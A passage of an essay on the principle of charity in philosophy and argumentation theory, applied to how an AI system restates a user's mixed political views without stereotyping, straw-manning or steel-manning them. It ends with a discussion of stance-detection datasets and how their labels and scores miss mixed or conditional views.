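In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines trying to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from a complete physical description of him and his history. Under the principle of charity, one of six that Lewis lists for this task, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. A crude version would attribute the interpreter's own beliefs and desires to him wherever possible. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for Karl's life history. If Karl's evidence was misleading, the interpreter should attribute to him the mistakes she would have made with the same evidence, and shouldn't credit him with believing truths he has had no reason to accept.

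In Lewis's improved version, there must be a single method of reasoning, M, and a single set of basic values, V, that work for both parties:

M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

In Lewis's version, the interpreter attributes reasoning and values as similar as possible to their own, but the resulting opinions can be very different. The match is only approximate because upbringing also affects reasoning and values. Karl, for example, may have learned to like raw eel. An assistant that favored more immigration could therefore report that Ruth wants much less without being uncharitable, since someone who reasoned the same way from her experience might well reach that view. Clough observes that nearly everyone in American politics claims to be protecting the most marginalized people, but that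 they disagree about who those people are. This is roughly what we would expect from Lewis's version, since similar values combined with different beliefs can produce opposed politics.

Richard Grandy had proposed a similar rule, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs and desires connect with one another and with the world much as other people's do. She then attributes to the speaker the beliefs and desires that she, the interpreter, would have in the same circumstances.

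Following Grandy can give a different answer from maximizing truth. Suppose Ruth read last week that a new health bill would cover everybody. Last night Congress narrowed it to children, but she hasn't heard, and today she writes, "The new bill covers everybody." A second new bill, which she has never heard of, does cover everybody. An interpreter who maximized truth would take her to mean the second bill, while one who followed Grandy would take her to mean the bill she read about and to be unaware of the change, which is plainly the better reading.

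To answer "What would I think in her place?", the interpreter has to know her circumstances. Lewis's interpreter has Karl's entire history, but an assistant may have only the facts that Ruth is American and wants less immigration. It may fill in the rest of her circumstances from other people who fit that description. If it does, it is answering "What would someone like her think?", and its answer will be the bundle of views associated with those people. This is close to the two-step process that Fu and colleagues described in models that had a user's political type but none of the user's opinions.

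The change is easy to miss because both questions sound sympathetic. The principle of humanity, properly applied, starts from what Ruth has seen and said, including her sentence about health insurance, instead of from a category which that sentence shows she doesn't fit, as the substitute question does.

Lewis's other principles give more weight to Ruth's words. One is that a person's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy. Ruth has no obvious reason to deceive an assistant about health insurance.

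Lewis's preferred order of interpretation is riskier to copy. He would first settle Karl's beliefs and desires from his life history and all his behavior, treating speech as just one kind of behavior, and only then work out what Karl's words mean. He thought Davidson's approach put too much emphasis on language. Lewis's order may be right for an interpreter who knows every physical fact about Karl. But if an assistant decided what Ruth thinks before interpreting her four sentences, it would have little to go on except the type of person she appears to be.

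### An unusual set of opinions can be consistent

The coherence version of charity seems the most likely to lead a model to misattribute views to Ruth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's interpreter as attributing the beliefs that make for "the most coherent story" about the speaker, and a familiar bundle of political views can seem more coherent than her three opinions. Davidson and Lewis were not writing about political bundles, so the argument against attributing the bundle to Ruth extends their work and should not be read as their view.

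A set of opinions is inconsistent if there is no possible situation in which they could all be true, or all be put into practice. It is unusual if few people in a given population hold it, but consistency doesn't depend on who holds the opinions. Describing one situation in which all the opinions hold proves that the set is consistent. Ruth's could all hold in a country that cuts immigration by three quarters, insures every resident out of taxes, chooses a permanent site for nuclear waste, and then builds enough reactors to replace most of its coal and gas. The program might be expensive or unwise, but no part of it rules out another.

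A faithful reading of Ruth keeps her support for public insurance, while a tidy one replaces it with support for private insurance. Both sets of opinions are consistent, so logical coherence gives no reason to prefer the tidy reading. The tidy reading is also less accurate, and it makes her look less rational because it implies that, for no apparent reason, she wrote a clear sentence in favor of something she opposes.

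Ruth's views would really be inconsistent if she had added, "Start building reactors this year, whatever happens with the waste." That plan conflicts with her condition that the waste question be settled first. Ludwig notes that people can rationally have conflicting desires but not conflicting plans, because nobody can carry out both plans. The assumption that her views are coherent would then be a reason to reread both sentences, and perhaps to ask whether she had changed her mind or meant a small test reactor.

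A rational person need not settle every issue by one principle, even if coherence requires opinions to support one another as well as avoid contradiction. A conservative may oppose public insurance, gun laws and high taxes out of a single distrust of government. Ruth offers no such principle, but she might think that a state owes most to the people who already live in it, which would support both lower immigration and insurance for everybody. She hasn't said so, and an assistant that reported this as her reason would be guessing. If Converse was right that bundles of opinions are mostly social, there is also no special reason to think the standard bundles are the reasonable ones.

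Coherence justifies some inferences beyond what a person has said. *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* states that a person is committed to the logical consequences of her commitments, whether or not she would assent to them. But holding one opinion does not commit her to another that merely tends to occur with it.

### When the interpreter needs generalizations

The best argument for the tidy reading is that an interpreter with little evidence has to rely on regularities about people. Ludwig doubts that Davidson can prove correspondence to be a condition of all language. The proof would need the premise that any possible speaker could correctly interpret any other from public evidence, which Ludwig thinks doesn't follow from the fact that language is for communication. But he adds that we can still interpret one another, using what we know about our own psychology and the fact that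 other people have similar bodies and live in similar surroundings. Lewis (1983) later admitted, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl, the person being interpreted, were a unique being. If interpreters may use facts about people in general, it is hard to see why an assistant shouldn't use the fact that Americans who want immigration cut tend to oppose public insurance.

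When a user's words leave the matter open, a model may use what people with similar opinions tend to want as evidence. If Ruth had written only "We need to sort out health care", the wishes of people who share her other opinions would help show what she meant. But this reply now defends the tidy reading as more common instead of more coherent. How common an opinion is counts only as a prior, and Ruth's clear statement about insurance outweighs it.

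An interpreter can also trust some generalizations more than others. People with normal eyesight almost always notice a rabbit in front of them, but many people who want less immigration do not oppose public insurance, and Ruth has said that she is one of them.

Some users do contradict themselves, and charity can be a reason to cover this up. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, whose argument *A New Approach to Charity* sets out, distinguish five strengths of the principle:

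1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give special favor to the interpretation that they are irrational.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing.
4. Interpret them as irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never interpret them as irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett accept the rules up to the demand for an empirical account and reject the two stronger ones. Their example is Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel apparently did believe that motion is contradictory. A charitable translator could remove the contradiction by finding other meanings for "and" and "not", but Thagard and Nisbett think this would fail to take him seriously.

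An assistant can make the same mistake when it summarizes the views of a user who wants lower taxes, more spending and no borrowing. If it drops one of the three without comment, the summary will be more consistent than the user's views. It can instead point out the conflict and ask the user which of the three matters most.

### What a theory of meaning leaves open

In his work on radical interpretation, Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person settle what that person believes and means. He used an imagined interpreter who knows all those facts only to dramatize this question, and wrote that radical interpretation is "not any real-life task" of finding out about Karl, the person being interpreted. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis against several objections based on misunderstandings of how the theory is supposed to work. Quine's question was similarly abstract.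 According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he was claiming that no single correct meaning exists to be known, rather than that it is hard to know what someone means.

An assistant has a much easier task than Quine's linguist because it shares a language with Ruth and was trained on a great deal of text by people who use her words as she does. *A New Approach to Charity* argues that Quine and Davidson moved too quickly from interpreting unknown tribes to interpreting neighbors. The difference between the cases is one of degree, but it is large. A radical interpreter has to assume widespread agreement in order to begin at all. An assistant can already interpret "immigration" and "cut", so it doesn't need to assume that Ruth agrees with it, or with anyone else, about whether immigration should be cut.

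Davidson also accepted that several interpretations may fit everything a speaker says and does equally well, and compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The two scales use different numbers, but the warmer of two rooms is the same on both. His point therefore doesn't allow an assistant to report whichever stance it likes. Interpreting Ruth as opposing public insurance misstates what she wants, and fits her message far worse than the faithful interpretation does.

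The theory is also about a speaker's beliefs taken together. Davidson held that to understand other people we must "count them right in most matters". An assistant could understand every word Ruth wrote, credit her with thousands of true beliefs about the world, and report two of her three opinions correctly, but reverse her view on immigration. It would still have counted her right in most matters. Ruth would have good reason to complain, because a rule about most of her beliefs allows an interpreter to get any one of them completely wrong.

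## Charity towards arguments, and the straw man

Argumentation theorists, who study how people give and criticize reasons, apply charity to single arguments. They assume that the interpreter already understands the speaker's language, whereas Davidson's principle addressed how the interpreter comes to understand it. The interpreter still has to work out what an argument claims, and how its reasons support the claim, before judging it. An assistant does this whenever it summarizes a user's case, drafts a letter for them or argues back.

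Ruth's message contained opinions but no reasons. Suppose she now adds a reason: "We should cut immigration way down, because the clinics around here are already full."

### How far to improve an argument

Michael Scriven gave the classic account of charity in 1976. He told interpreters to look for the best reading of a passage, and to reinterpret it slightly if that brought it closer to what a sensible person would have meant. His reasons were ethical and practical. Criticism should be fair, and if a critic attacks a weak version of an argument, the person who made it can easily repair it and the critic has to start again.

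Govier (1987) objects in *A New Approach to Charity* that this advice allows too much rewriting. The mildest form of charity, which nobody disputes, only means reading carefully, with attention to irony, qualifications and context. Strong charity means making the argument as plausible and well reasoned as possible, even if the interpreter has to add, drop or alter claims. Govier defends a moderate version, in which the interpreter follows the wording, the context and any background knowledge about the speaker, and chooses the most plausible reading only when this evidence leaves several readings equally open.

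Two of Govier's examples show the difference. The president of Canada's atomic energy company said that radioactive waste could be "safely" buried deep underground. He could have meant with no risk, or with a small and acceptable risk. Govier chooses the second reading because it is more likely to be true. In the other example, a newspaper columnist wrote that nuclear weapons "will not disappear". "Not in the foreseeable future" would have been easier to defend, but the columnist had presented the claim as one of two certainties, so Govier takes the columnist's words literally.

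In Ruth's argument, "full" could mean that the clinics never have a free appointment or that people wait a long time for one. Under moderate charity, a reader would choose the second meaning because it is more likely to be true. "Way down" clearly means a large cut, so reading it as a small one would misstate her view, even if a small cut might be easier to defend.

Strong charity would go further and repair the argument. Immigrants also work in clinics, so a large cut in immigration could make the waits longer. An interpreter could fix this by assuming Ruth would exempt doctors and nurses. That would improve the argument, but she wrote nothing about exemptions and may not want any.

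Govier argues that interpreters should stop at moderate charity because people argue to exchange reasons with others who disagree, which is pointless if the interpreter turns every argument into one they already accept. The philosopher Jonathan Adler thought the point of arguing is to find out whether the conclusion is true, and that the strongest version of an argument tests it most severely. Govier replied that this tests a different argument from the one the speaker gave.

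An assistant can accept both positions because users ask for different things. If Ruth asks for the best case for cutting immigration, she wants Adler's version, including the exemptions. If she asks for a summary of her own case, she wants Govier's version, and it would be a mistake to write Adler's and label it "your view".

### Straw men and steel men

A straw man is a distorted version of someone's position that is easier to attack than the original. *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation* (2017) lists misquoting, misreporting and taking words out of context as ways to make one. "So you blame immigrants for everything that's wrong with health care" would be a straw man of Ruth's argument. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) sets out a classification by the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey that also includes two less obvious cases. A critic can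 pick out the weakest of someone's arguments and ignore the rest, or attack a view that the person never put forward at all.

A steel man is a restatement of someone's argument that makes it as strong as possible. People usually recommend it as a courtesy and as a cure for straw men. Some also use the term for a restatement that is merely accurate, but Younis points out that accuracy doesn't require strengthening. Aikin and Casey call a distortion that improves an argument an iron man, which makes it clearer that the restater has changed the speaker's position, though for the better.

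A steel man can turn Ruth into a standard conservative: "A country that can't control its borders can't enforce its other laws, and free public services attract more people than taxpayers can support. Immigration and public benefits should both come down." Some readers would find this more convincing than a remark about full clinics, but it replaces her reason with a different one and commits her to opposing the tax-funded insurance she asked for.

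Another can turn her into a standard progressive: "Full clinics are the result of years of underinvestment. With universal coverage and enough staff, communities could care for everyone, newcomers included." This keeps her observation about the clinics and her support for insurance, but reverses her conclusion about immigration.

Both versions are polite, so a reviewer who checked only for hostility would pass them. A model has probably read thousands of polished arguments like these and far fewer that combine Ruth's views, so telling it to "make her argument as strong as possible" may well push it towards one of these two versions.

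Interpreters can also be tempted to fill gaps in an argument. Ruth's argument from full clinics to less immigration needs another premise, such as that fewer immigrants would mean shorter waits. In *The Paradox of Charity*, Lewiński (2012) reports Douglas Walton and Chris Reed's warning that charitable interpreters who supply missing premises tend to produce a kind of straw man, because the arguer never endorsed the addition. An assistant can avoid this by telling Ruth that her argument needs the premise, without claiming that she believes it.

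### Charity to one side at the other's expense

Lewiński considers cases where an analyst has to interpret two people who disagree. In his example, a graduate student says the weekend wasn't bad, because "some of us managed to get a ticket" to a sold-out concert. A friend who has heard that it was a disaster asks how many "some" is. In logic, "some" can mean just one, so a single ticket would make the student's statement true. In ordinary conversation it suggests at least three, so if only one person got in, the friend has a good objection. An analyst who has to decide between them will favor one of them by choosing a reading.

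Lewiński sets the problem out as six statements that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. An analyst is obliged to be charitable to an arguer.
2. In a competitive discussion, charity to the person defending a claim is usually uncharitable to the critic.
3. Charity to the critic is usually uncharitable to the defender.
4. The analyst therefore can't meet every obligation.
5. The analyst is required to meet every obligation.
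6. Nobody is required to do the impossible.

Lewiński narrows the first statement. The arguers owe each other no charity, and each may raise the easiest objection as long as it rests on a plausible reading. The analyst should use charity only when the wording and context leave real doubt and the two parties can't agree on a meaning. Even then, the analyst should extend it only to the defender in constructive contexts, such as a discussion among friends, and only to the critic in contexts meant to test a claim. Lewiński is wary of helping the defender by default because some speakers are vague on purpose. They want listeners to hear "most" and, when challenged, to be able to retreat to "at least one".

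Ruth pastes in a quarrel with her brother and asks an assistant who is right. She wrote that everybody should have health insurance, and he replied, "So every tourist gets a free hip replacement?" If "everybody" means every resident, her brother has attacked a straw man. If it means everybody in the country, he has raised a real difficulty. An assistant that chooses the first reading out of kindness to Ruth, without saying so, makes her brother look foolish. It could instead tell her that his objection works against only one reading, and ask which she meant. Lewiński considers analysing both readings like this illuminating but laborious, though for one word it takes only a sentence.

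Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez (2025), in *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity*, draw on Davidson to defend charity against the paradox. They accept that an analyst can't use charity to choose between two opposed positions, but argue that without it the people holding them couldn't meaningfully disagree. That seems right, but it doesn't solve Lewiński's practical problem, because the analyst still has to decide how to interpret "everybody".

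### Whether people owe each other charity

Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, argues that people in an argument owe each other more than a plausible reading. In her view, they also have a duty to assume that the other person has real reasons, at least from that person's own point of view, and that this point of view has some merit. Other considerations can outweigh the duty.

Her first argument is about respect. Anyone who argues with another person at least pretends to consider that person's reasons. Someone who then makes no real effort to understand those reasons is deceiving the other person and treating them as less than an equal, which is humiliating. Her second argument is about consequences. People suffer when they realize that nobody is trying to understand them, and a decision may ignore their interests if the people making it misunderstood them.

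The argument from consequences applies more easily to assistants. If Ruth asks an assistant for a letter to her senator, gets a standard conservative one, and sends it without reading it closely, the senator's office will record one more opponent of public insurance. It is much less clear whether software can humiliate someone in Stevens's sense, since her argument concerns what equals owe each other.

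Stevens gives three reasons why asking the speaker what they mean isn't always enough. The speaker may be unable to put the point any better, the situation may not allow questions, and the interpreter may not notice that there is anything to ask about. The last is the most serious for an assistant, because if it has already taken Ruth for a conservative, her remark about full clinics will seem perfectly clear.

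Stevens partly agrees with Lewiński about competitive argument. When two people are evenly matched and care more about the truth than about winning, each can look after their own case. But if one is much stronger, the contest rewards quick wits rather than good reasons. A user who struggles to put a view into words is at a disadvantage against a fluent assistant, so on Stevens's account the assistant should make more effort to understand than a debating opponent would.

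### Objections from the people who are asked to be charitable

Lockard (2023) argues in *The Charitability Gap* that academic philosophers differ both in whom they read charitably and in whom they expect charity from. Lockard is especially concerned with critics of racist or sexist texts, whose colleagues tell them to read the author more charitably. These critics then have to keep working within a view that demeans them, and may leave out some of what they have to say because they expect it to be received poorly. Lockard still hesitates to reject charity altogether, since that would be a kind of purity politics.

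In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens discusses this objection and another of Lockard's, that mainstream readers use charity to make minority speakers' arguments resemble familiar ones. The familiar version is easier to accept, so it can replace the original. The speaker then finds it hard to complain, because the reader was trying to be kind. Ruth could have the same difficulty objecting to a flattering summary.

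Stevens replies by distinguishing two kinds of charity. Egocentric charity looks for a reading that the interpreter would find convincing, which distorts the argument. Emic charity, a term borrowed from anthropology, looks for a reading that makes sense from the speaker's point of view. It avoids the distortion, but it can reduce the speaker to an object of study, as when someone says "I can see why a person like you would think that" without considering whether the person might be right. Stevens recommends using both, for example by working out the speaker's reason and then asking whether the interpreter could share it. If the argument would have to change to become convincing, the interpreter has found an objection and should raise it openly instead of rewriting the argument.

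With Ruth, an assistant would first establish that she is worried about waits at local clinics. It would then ask whether less immigration would shorten them, and notice that many clinic staff are immigrants. It would raise this with her as a difficulty. An assistant using strong charity would instead have added to her position an exemption for nurses that she never stated. To summarize her view, the assistant needs only the first step, because Ruth hasn't asked whether she's right.

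Stevens's procedure addresses Lockard's worry about distortion better than the worry about who has to do the work. Stevens accepts that people may refuse charity when it would expose them to serious harm, and that powerful people can be wrong to demand it. But her procedure takes more effort than ordinary charity, so an unequal demand for it would be even more burdensome.

*Interpretation Under Oppression* raises a different problem with charity, which is that it means considering harm to the person being interpreted but not to third parties. If a user's remark about immigrants could express either a policy preference or contempt, the kinder reading protects the user but may harm immigrants. This is a good reason not to judge a reading's accuracy by its kindness. An assistant that can't tell which the user meant should leave both readings open.

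### How stereotypes change what a hearer understands

Moderate charity lets an interpreter use background knowledge about the speaker, which is also how stereotypes enter the interpretation. Ruth's past complaints about clinic waits are knowledge about Ruth herself, but the fact that she lives in a rural county is an identity cue, and guessing her opinions from it relies on what other people think.

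Philosophers had mostly discussed how prejudice makes hearers believe a speaker less. Peet (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in utterance interpretation*, argues that stereotypes can also change what hearers think the speaker said. Suppose two users write, "We have to settle where the waste goes before we build reactors." An assistant may read this as a complaint about slow permits if it takes the user for a conservative, and as polite opposition to nuclear power if it takes the user for an environmental activist, though neither user wrote either of those things.

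Two of the wrongs Peet identifies are that hearers hold speakers responsible for claims they never meant to make, and that the misreading seems to confirm the prejudice. When a hearer expects foolish opinions from someone and so hears one, their low opinion of the speaker seems justified. Peet also warns against correcting only the hearer's trust. A hearer who trusts the speaker more but still misunderstands them will come to believe something the speaker never said, which harms the hearer and does the speaker little good. Similarly, telling an assistant to respect Ruth's opinions won't help her if it is mistaken about what they are.

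This can wrong Ruth even if she doesn't belong to a disadvantaged group. Dominik (2025) argues that interpretive injustice can also happen to members of dominant groups and need not be systematic. It occurs when someone interprets a statement using the concepts of a social or linguistic group other than the speaker's, and the two groups' concepts differ in relevant ways. A small example might be reading "I'm not on anyone's side" as "undecided", as a party strategist would.

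### How well people restate the other side, and whether it pays

People also find it hard to represent their opponents' arguments. Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health insurance reform of 2010, to write the most common arguments for and against it, and rewarded them for doing it well. This resembles an ideological Turing test, in which people try to pass as their opponents. Software then compared the imitations with what each side wrote, and found that partisans had only a limited ability to represent their opponents. Some political text in models' training data describes the writer's opponents, so models have had many poor restatements to learn from.

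Younis tested whether listeners penalize a bad restatement. In each of three experiments, 200 English-speaking participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities should receive a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated those arguments accurately, misstated them or skipped them. In all three versions, Speaker B went on to give the same argument for the other charity. Each participant saw all three kinds of reply, but only one per exchange.

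| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | Misstating compared with an accurate restatement | Misstating compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy B was | 0.39 lower | 0.35 lower |
| How reasonable B's reply was | 0.74 lower | 0.67 lower |
| How persuasive B was | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants in the third experiment were also asked which charity they would choose, and their answers again showed no significant difference. Misstating A's arguments therefore made participants trust B somewhat less but didn't make B's argument less convincing. Restating them accurately brought no measurable benefit over not mentioning them. One possible reason is that the accurate versions weren't rated as very accurate. In a preliminary test, 81 people gave them an average of 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy, compared with 2.54 for the misstatements. Younis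 also notes that B never tried to rebut A's arguments, and that the participants were onlookers, whereas the usual claims for fair restatement are about its effect on the opponent.

The participants could compare B's version with what A had just said. The senator who receives Ruth's letter can't do that, and neither can Ruth if an assistant misstates her views in a stored profile she never opens. Readers also seem less likely to notice a straw man when they have little at stake. In an earlier study that Younis describes, George Bizer and colleagues showed people statements from two invented candidates. A straw man helped the candidate who used it when the election was in a distant state, but not when it was in the participant's own state.

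### Four requirements of a faithful restatement

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended that people restate an opponent's position before criticizing it. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of the rule, as Younis gives it, the restatement should be so clear, vivid and fair that the opponent would find no fault with it. This asks for more than the absence of a straw man, and it also rules out a steel man that the opponent would reject. Together with the failures described above, it suggests four requirements for attributing a view to someone:

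1. The person's words support everything that the restatement ascribes to them.
2. Nothing central to the position is missing.
3. The restatement keeps the strength of the position and any conditions on it.
4. The person would recognize the result as their own view.

The exemption for nurses breaks the first requirement. A critic who answers only someone's weakest argument breaks the second, and an assistant that turns "way down" into "somewhat" breaks the third. The fourth is needed because a summary can get each item right and still mislead through emphasis. "You want to keep people out, and you'd also like the government to pay for insurance" might meet the first three requirements as an account of two of Ruth's opinions, but it makes the first sound far more important to her than the second.

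A summary of her first message that meets all four might be, "You want a large cut in immigration, tax-funded health insurance for everybody, and nuclear power as the main answer to climate change, provided the country first decides where to put the waste. You don't take either side."

The requirements can conflict, because a person may recognize a view as their own even though their words didn't support it. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, argues that people can fall for straw men of their own positions, particularly if they never fully worked out their reasons or have forgotten some of them. Lewiński describes a friendlier case, in which someone improves a speaker's muddled argument and the speaker says that this was what they had been trying to say all along. He doubts that there is a fact about which version was the speaker's real position, and prefers to ask what they have publicly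 committed themselves to. Stevens thinks it is difficult to find out what a speaker really means, but worth trying. An assistant can respect both views by recording what was said in order. For example, Ruth wrote that the clinics were full, the assistant suggested an exemption for nurses, and she agreed. The exemption is part of her view from then on, but it wasn't part of her original argument.

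Completeness can conflict with support when a position makes little sense without a reason that the person never gave. Support should then come first, because Ruth can easily supply a missing reason but may not notice an invented one. Completeness can also conflict with keeping conditions when space is short. If a profile has room for only one line, "On energy: favors nuclear power once the waste question is settled" is better than a list of three opinions without the condition. Readers can tell from the heading that the line covers only energy, but they couldn't tell from the list that a condition was missing.

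People also exaggerate. If Ruth wrote, "Not one more person should come in until the clinics have room," an assistant that took her literally would report that she wants a complete halt to immigration. She might disagree with that report if her neighbor was waiting for his wife to join him from abroad. Softening the sentence without asking would be a guess, even if a sensible one. The assistant can quote her exactly or ask whether she would make exceptions.

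## Sorting text into for, against and neutral

A one-word label for Ruth's view on nuclear power leaves out her condition about the waste, which a summary could include. Researchers who study opinion in large collections of text usually assign labels, a task they call stance detection. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) defines it as automatically determining whether a text's author is in favor of, against or neutral towards a target. An assistant does something similar when it saves "supports nuclear power" to a user's profile.

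### From a text and a target to a label

The procedure has four steps:

1. A researcher chooses a target, such as "nuclear power", and a short list of labels.
2. A classifier, which may be a language model, receives a text and the target.
3. The classifier returns one label from the list.
4. The researcher compares the classifier's labels with those that people gave the same texts.

SemEval-2016 was a competition in which 19 teams built classifiers for tweets about subjects such as atheism, feminism, Hillary Clinton and legal abortion. The labels were "favor", "against" and "neither". At least eight people labelled each tweet, and the organizers kept only those on which at least 60% agreed. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, a companion paper by Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), reports that 28% of the tweets failed this test, and suggests that some were vague or ungrammatical and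 that some annotators did poor work. But people may also disagree about a tweet because its author holds a mixed or conditional view, so the competition may have left out many of the hardest cases.

The label can depend on how the target is worded. A tweet that defends abortion rights is in favor of "legalization of abortion" but against the "pro-life movement". Ruth's sentence about nuclear power is hard to label if the target is "nuclear power", but "against" fits well if the target is "building reactors before choosing a waste site". A narrower target can capture a conditional view, but only if the researcher already knows the condition.

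A tweet can express a stance on a target without mentioning it. A reader could infer opposition to Donald Trump from a tweet that called Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate. If a tweet merely echoed somebody else's stance, as in a quotation or a news story, annotators were instructed to label it with that stance even when they couldn't tell what the tweeter thought. By this rule, a user who pastes in a senator's speech against immigration would count as against immigration, even if they only wanted a summary of it.

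Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines the task more precisely, as a form of textual entailment. A text entails a hypothesis if someone reading it would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Ruth's message entails "The author wants less immigration" and contradicts "The author opposes public health insurance". It neither entails nor contradicts "The author wants stricter gun laws".

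"Most likely true" is a weaker test than logical entailment, and the result depends on what the reader already believes. A reader who thinks nearly everyone who wants less immigration also opposes gun control might infer that Ruth opposes it too. Burnham rules this out by excluding predictions about subjects the text doesn't discuss.

Background knowledge still matters when a text bears on the target indirectly. Burnham found two tweets in the SemEval data that supported the Spanish-language channel Univision, which had fallen out with Trump. Annotators labelled one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew about the quarrel. Burnham suggests that a researcher who knows about it can use training examples to teach a classifier to associate support for Univision with opposition to Trump. This would probably improve the labels for most tweets about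 Univision, but it would mislabel a viewer who liked both the channel and Trump.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

"Neutral" or "neither" is a catch-all label, so all four of these invented messages could end up there if the target is nuclear power:

| Message | The writer's position on nuclear power |
|---|---|
| "I've read a lot about nuclear power and I don't mind either way." | No preference |
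| "I want immigration cut way down." | Unknown |
| "Nuclear is clean but slow to build. I see both sides." | A balanced view |
| "Nuclear should be our main answer, but only if we settle where the waste goes first." | Support, with a condition |

"Neutral" describes the first writer well and the third fairly well, but it would be a guess about the second. Every available label is wrong for the fourth sentence, which is Ruth's own. "Neutral" leaves out her support, "favor" leaves out her condition, and "against" reverses her view. Even a reader who understood her perfectly would misattribute a view to her if they had to choose from this list.

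The SemEval annotators had separate options for a neutral stance and for no clue about the stance. Under their instructions, a lack of support or opposition was not enough to make a tweet neutral. They chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of tweets, so the organizers merged the two options into "neither". That was reasonable with so few neutral tweets, but a classifier that learns from the merged label can't distinguish someone with no preference from someone who hasn't mentioned the subject.

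Other researchers have had to manufacture neutral examples. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) introduced VAST, a well-known dataset of reader comments from *The New York Times* with stances on thousands of topics. Annotators produced only 350 neutral examples, so Allaway and McKeown made more by pairing comments with random topics from elsewhere in the dataset, after checking that the new topic shared no words with the comment's own topics. For example, a comment praising medical websites became a neutral example for the topic "home schoolers". Random pairing produced roughly nine in ten of the dataset's 3,984 neutral examples.

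These labels are correct, because the comment about medical websites takes no position on home schoolers. But a classifier trained on them mainly learns to recognize comments that are off the subject. Ruth's sentence about nuclear power is on the subject, so the classifier would probably label it as for or against. VAST also leaves out how strongly people hold their views. Annotators rated each stance on a five-point scale, which Allaway and McKeown reduced to three labels.

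Egli, Mamié and colleagues (2023), in *Voting Booklet Bias*, added a neutral label without any neutral examples. They trained a classifier on comments by Swiss politicians for and against various proposals, then applied it to the official booklets that explain referendums to voters. For each statement, the classifier gave a probability *p* that it was in favor of the proposal. Egli and colleagues counted the statement as neutral if

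|*p* − ½| ≤ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of *p* across all the statements about that proposal. A statement with a *p* of 0.7 is therefore neutral if σ is 0.25 but in favor if σ is 0.15, so its label depends on the other statements in the booklet.

The formula also treats the writer as neutral when the classifier is uncertain. For example, it labelled as neutral the statement that Switzerland's animal protection laws are among the strictest in the world. In a referendum on ending factory farming, many voters would take that as a reason to vote no. Egli and colleagues acknowledge that "neither" might be a more accurate label, but use "neutral" for simplicity.

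### A separate label for mixed views

Adding a label for mixed views avoids some of these problems. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) sorted passages about migrants into solidarity, anti-solidarity, mixed and none. Solidarity here means a willingness to share resources, and a mixed passage contains both supportive and opposing elements. If Ruth wrote, "Cut immigration way down, but insure everyone who's already here," a classifier limited to "for" and "against" would miss half of her view. A "mixed" label would record that her view had two sides, but not what they were.

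Kostikova and colleagues tested the models on 2,184 passages labelled by trained annotators. When the other annotators had chosen "mixed", the remaining annotator agreed 42% of the time. GPT-5 labelled 27% of the mixed passages as mixed, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled 24% that way. The models tended to choose a one-sided label instead, apparently because they overlooked the weaker signs of the opposing view. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, labelling 47% of the mixed passages correctly.

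All of these models are much weaker than the current best, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed. The human figure is also low. Some passages are hard to classify, and a model that disagrees with the annotators about one may have a defensible reading.

Models sometimes attributed an anti-migrant view to speakers who were criticizing it. Kostikova and colleagues checked the labels of three open models by hand and found this error in 7.9% of 479 anti-solidarity labels from 2015 onwards. It was the main reason two of the models overused the label for speakers from the Greens and the Left. The models didn't see speakers' names or parties, so those cues can't have caused the error. An assistant could make the same mistake with a user who quotes an argument to rebut it.

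Kostikova and colleagues also adjusted the estimated share of each label in each decade by comparing the models' labels with human labels on a sample of passages. In a test, this reduced the typical error in those shares from 0.077 to 0.042. The adjustment helps a historian who wants to know how parliament's attitude changed, but it doesn't correct the labels on individual speeches.

### How a classifier can score 90% and find no mixed texts

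In a hypothetical set of 100 texts, 45 are for a proposal, 45 are against it and 10 are mixed. A classifier that labels the 90 one-sided texts correctly, but labels five of the mixed texts "for" and the other five "against", is 90% accurate.

Researchers often report another score, F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "for", precision (P) is the share of the classifier's "for" labels that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of the texts really in favor that the classifier finds. Then

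F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the example, precision is 45/50, or 0.9, and recall is 45/45, or 1, so F1 is 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. The score for "against" is the same, so the average of the two is also about 0.95, even though the classifier found none of the mixed texts.

SemEval-2016 ranked its teams by this average of the F1 scores for "favor" and "against", leaving out the score for "neither". Mohammad and colleagues point out that errors on "neither" tweets still lower the result, because they reduce precision. In the example, forcing the ten mixed texts onto a side lowers the average from 1 to 0.95. But a classifier can lose just as much by looking for mixed texts. Suppose a second classifier finds all ten but also labels five texts from each side as mixed:

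| Score | Finds no mixed texts | Finds all ten mixed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average F1 for "for" and "against" | 0.947 | 0.941 |
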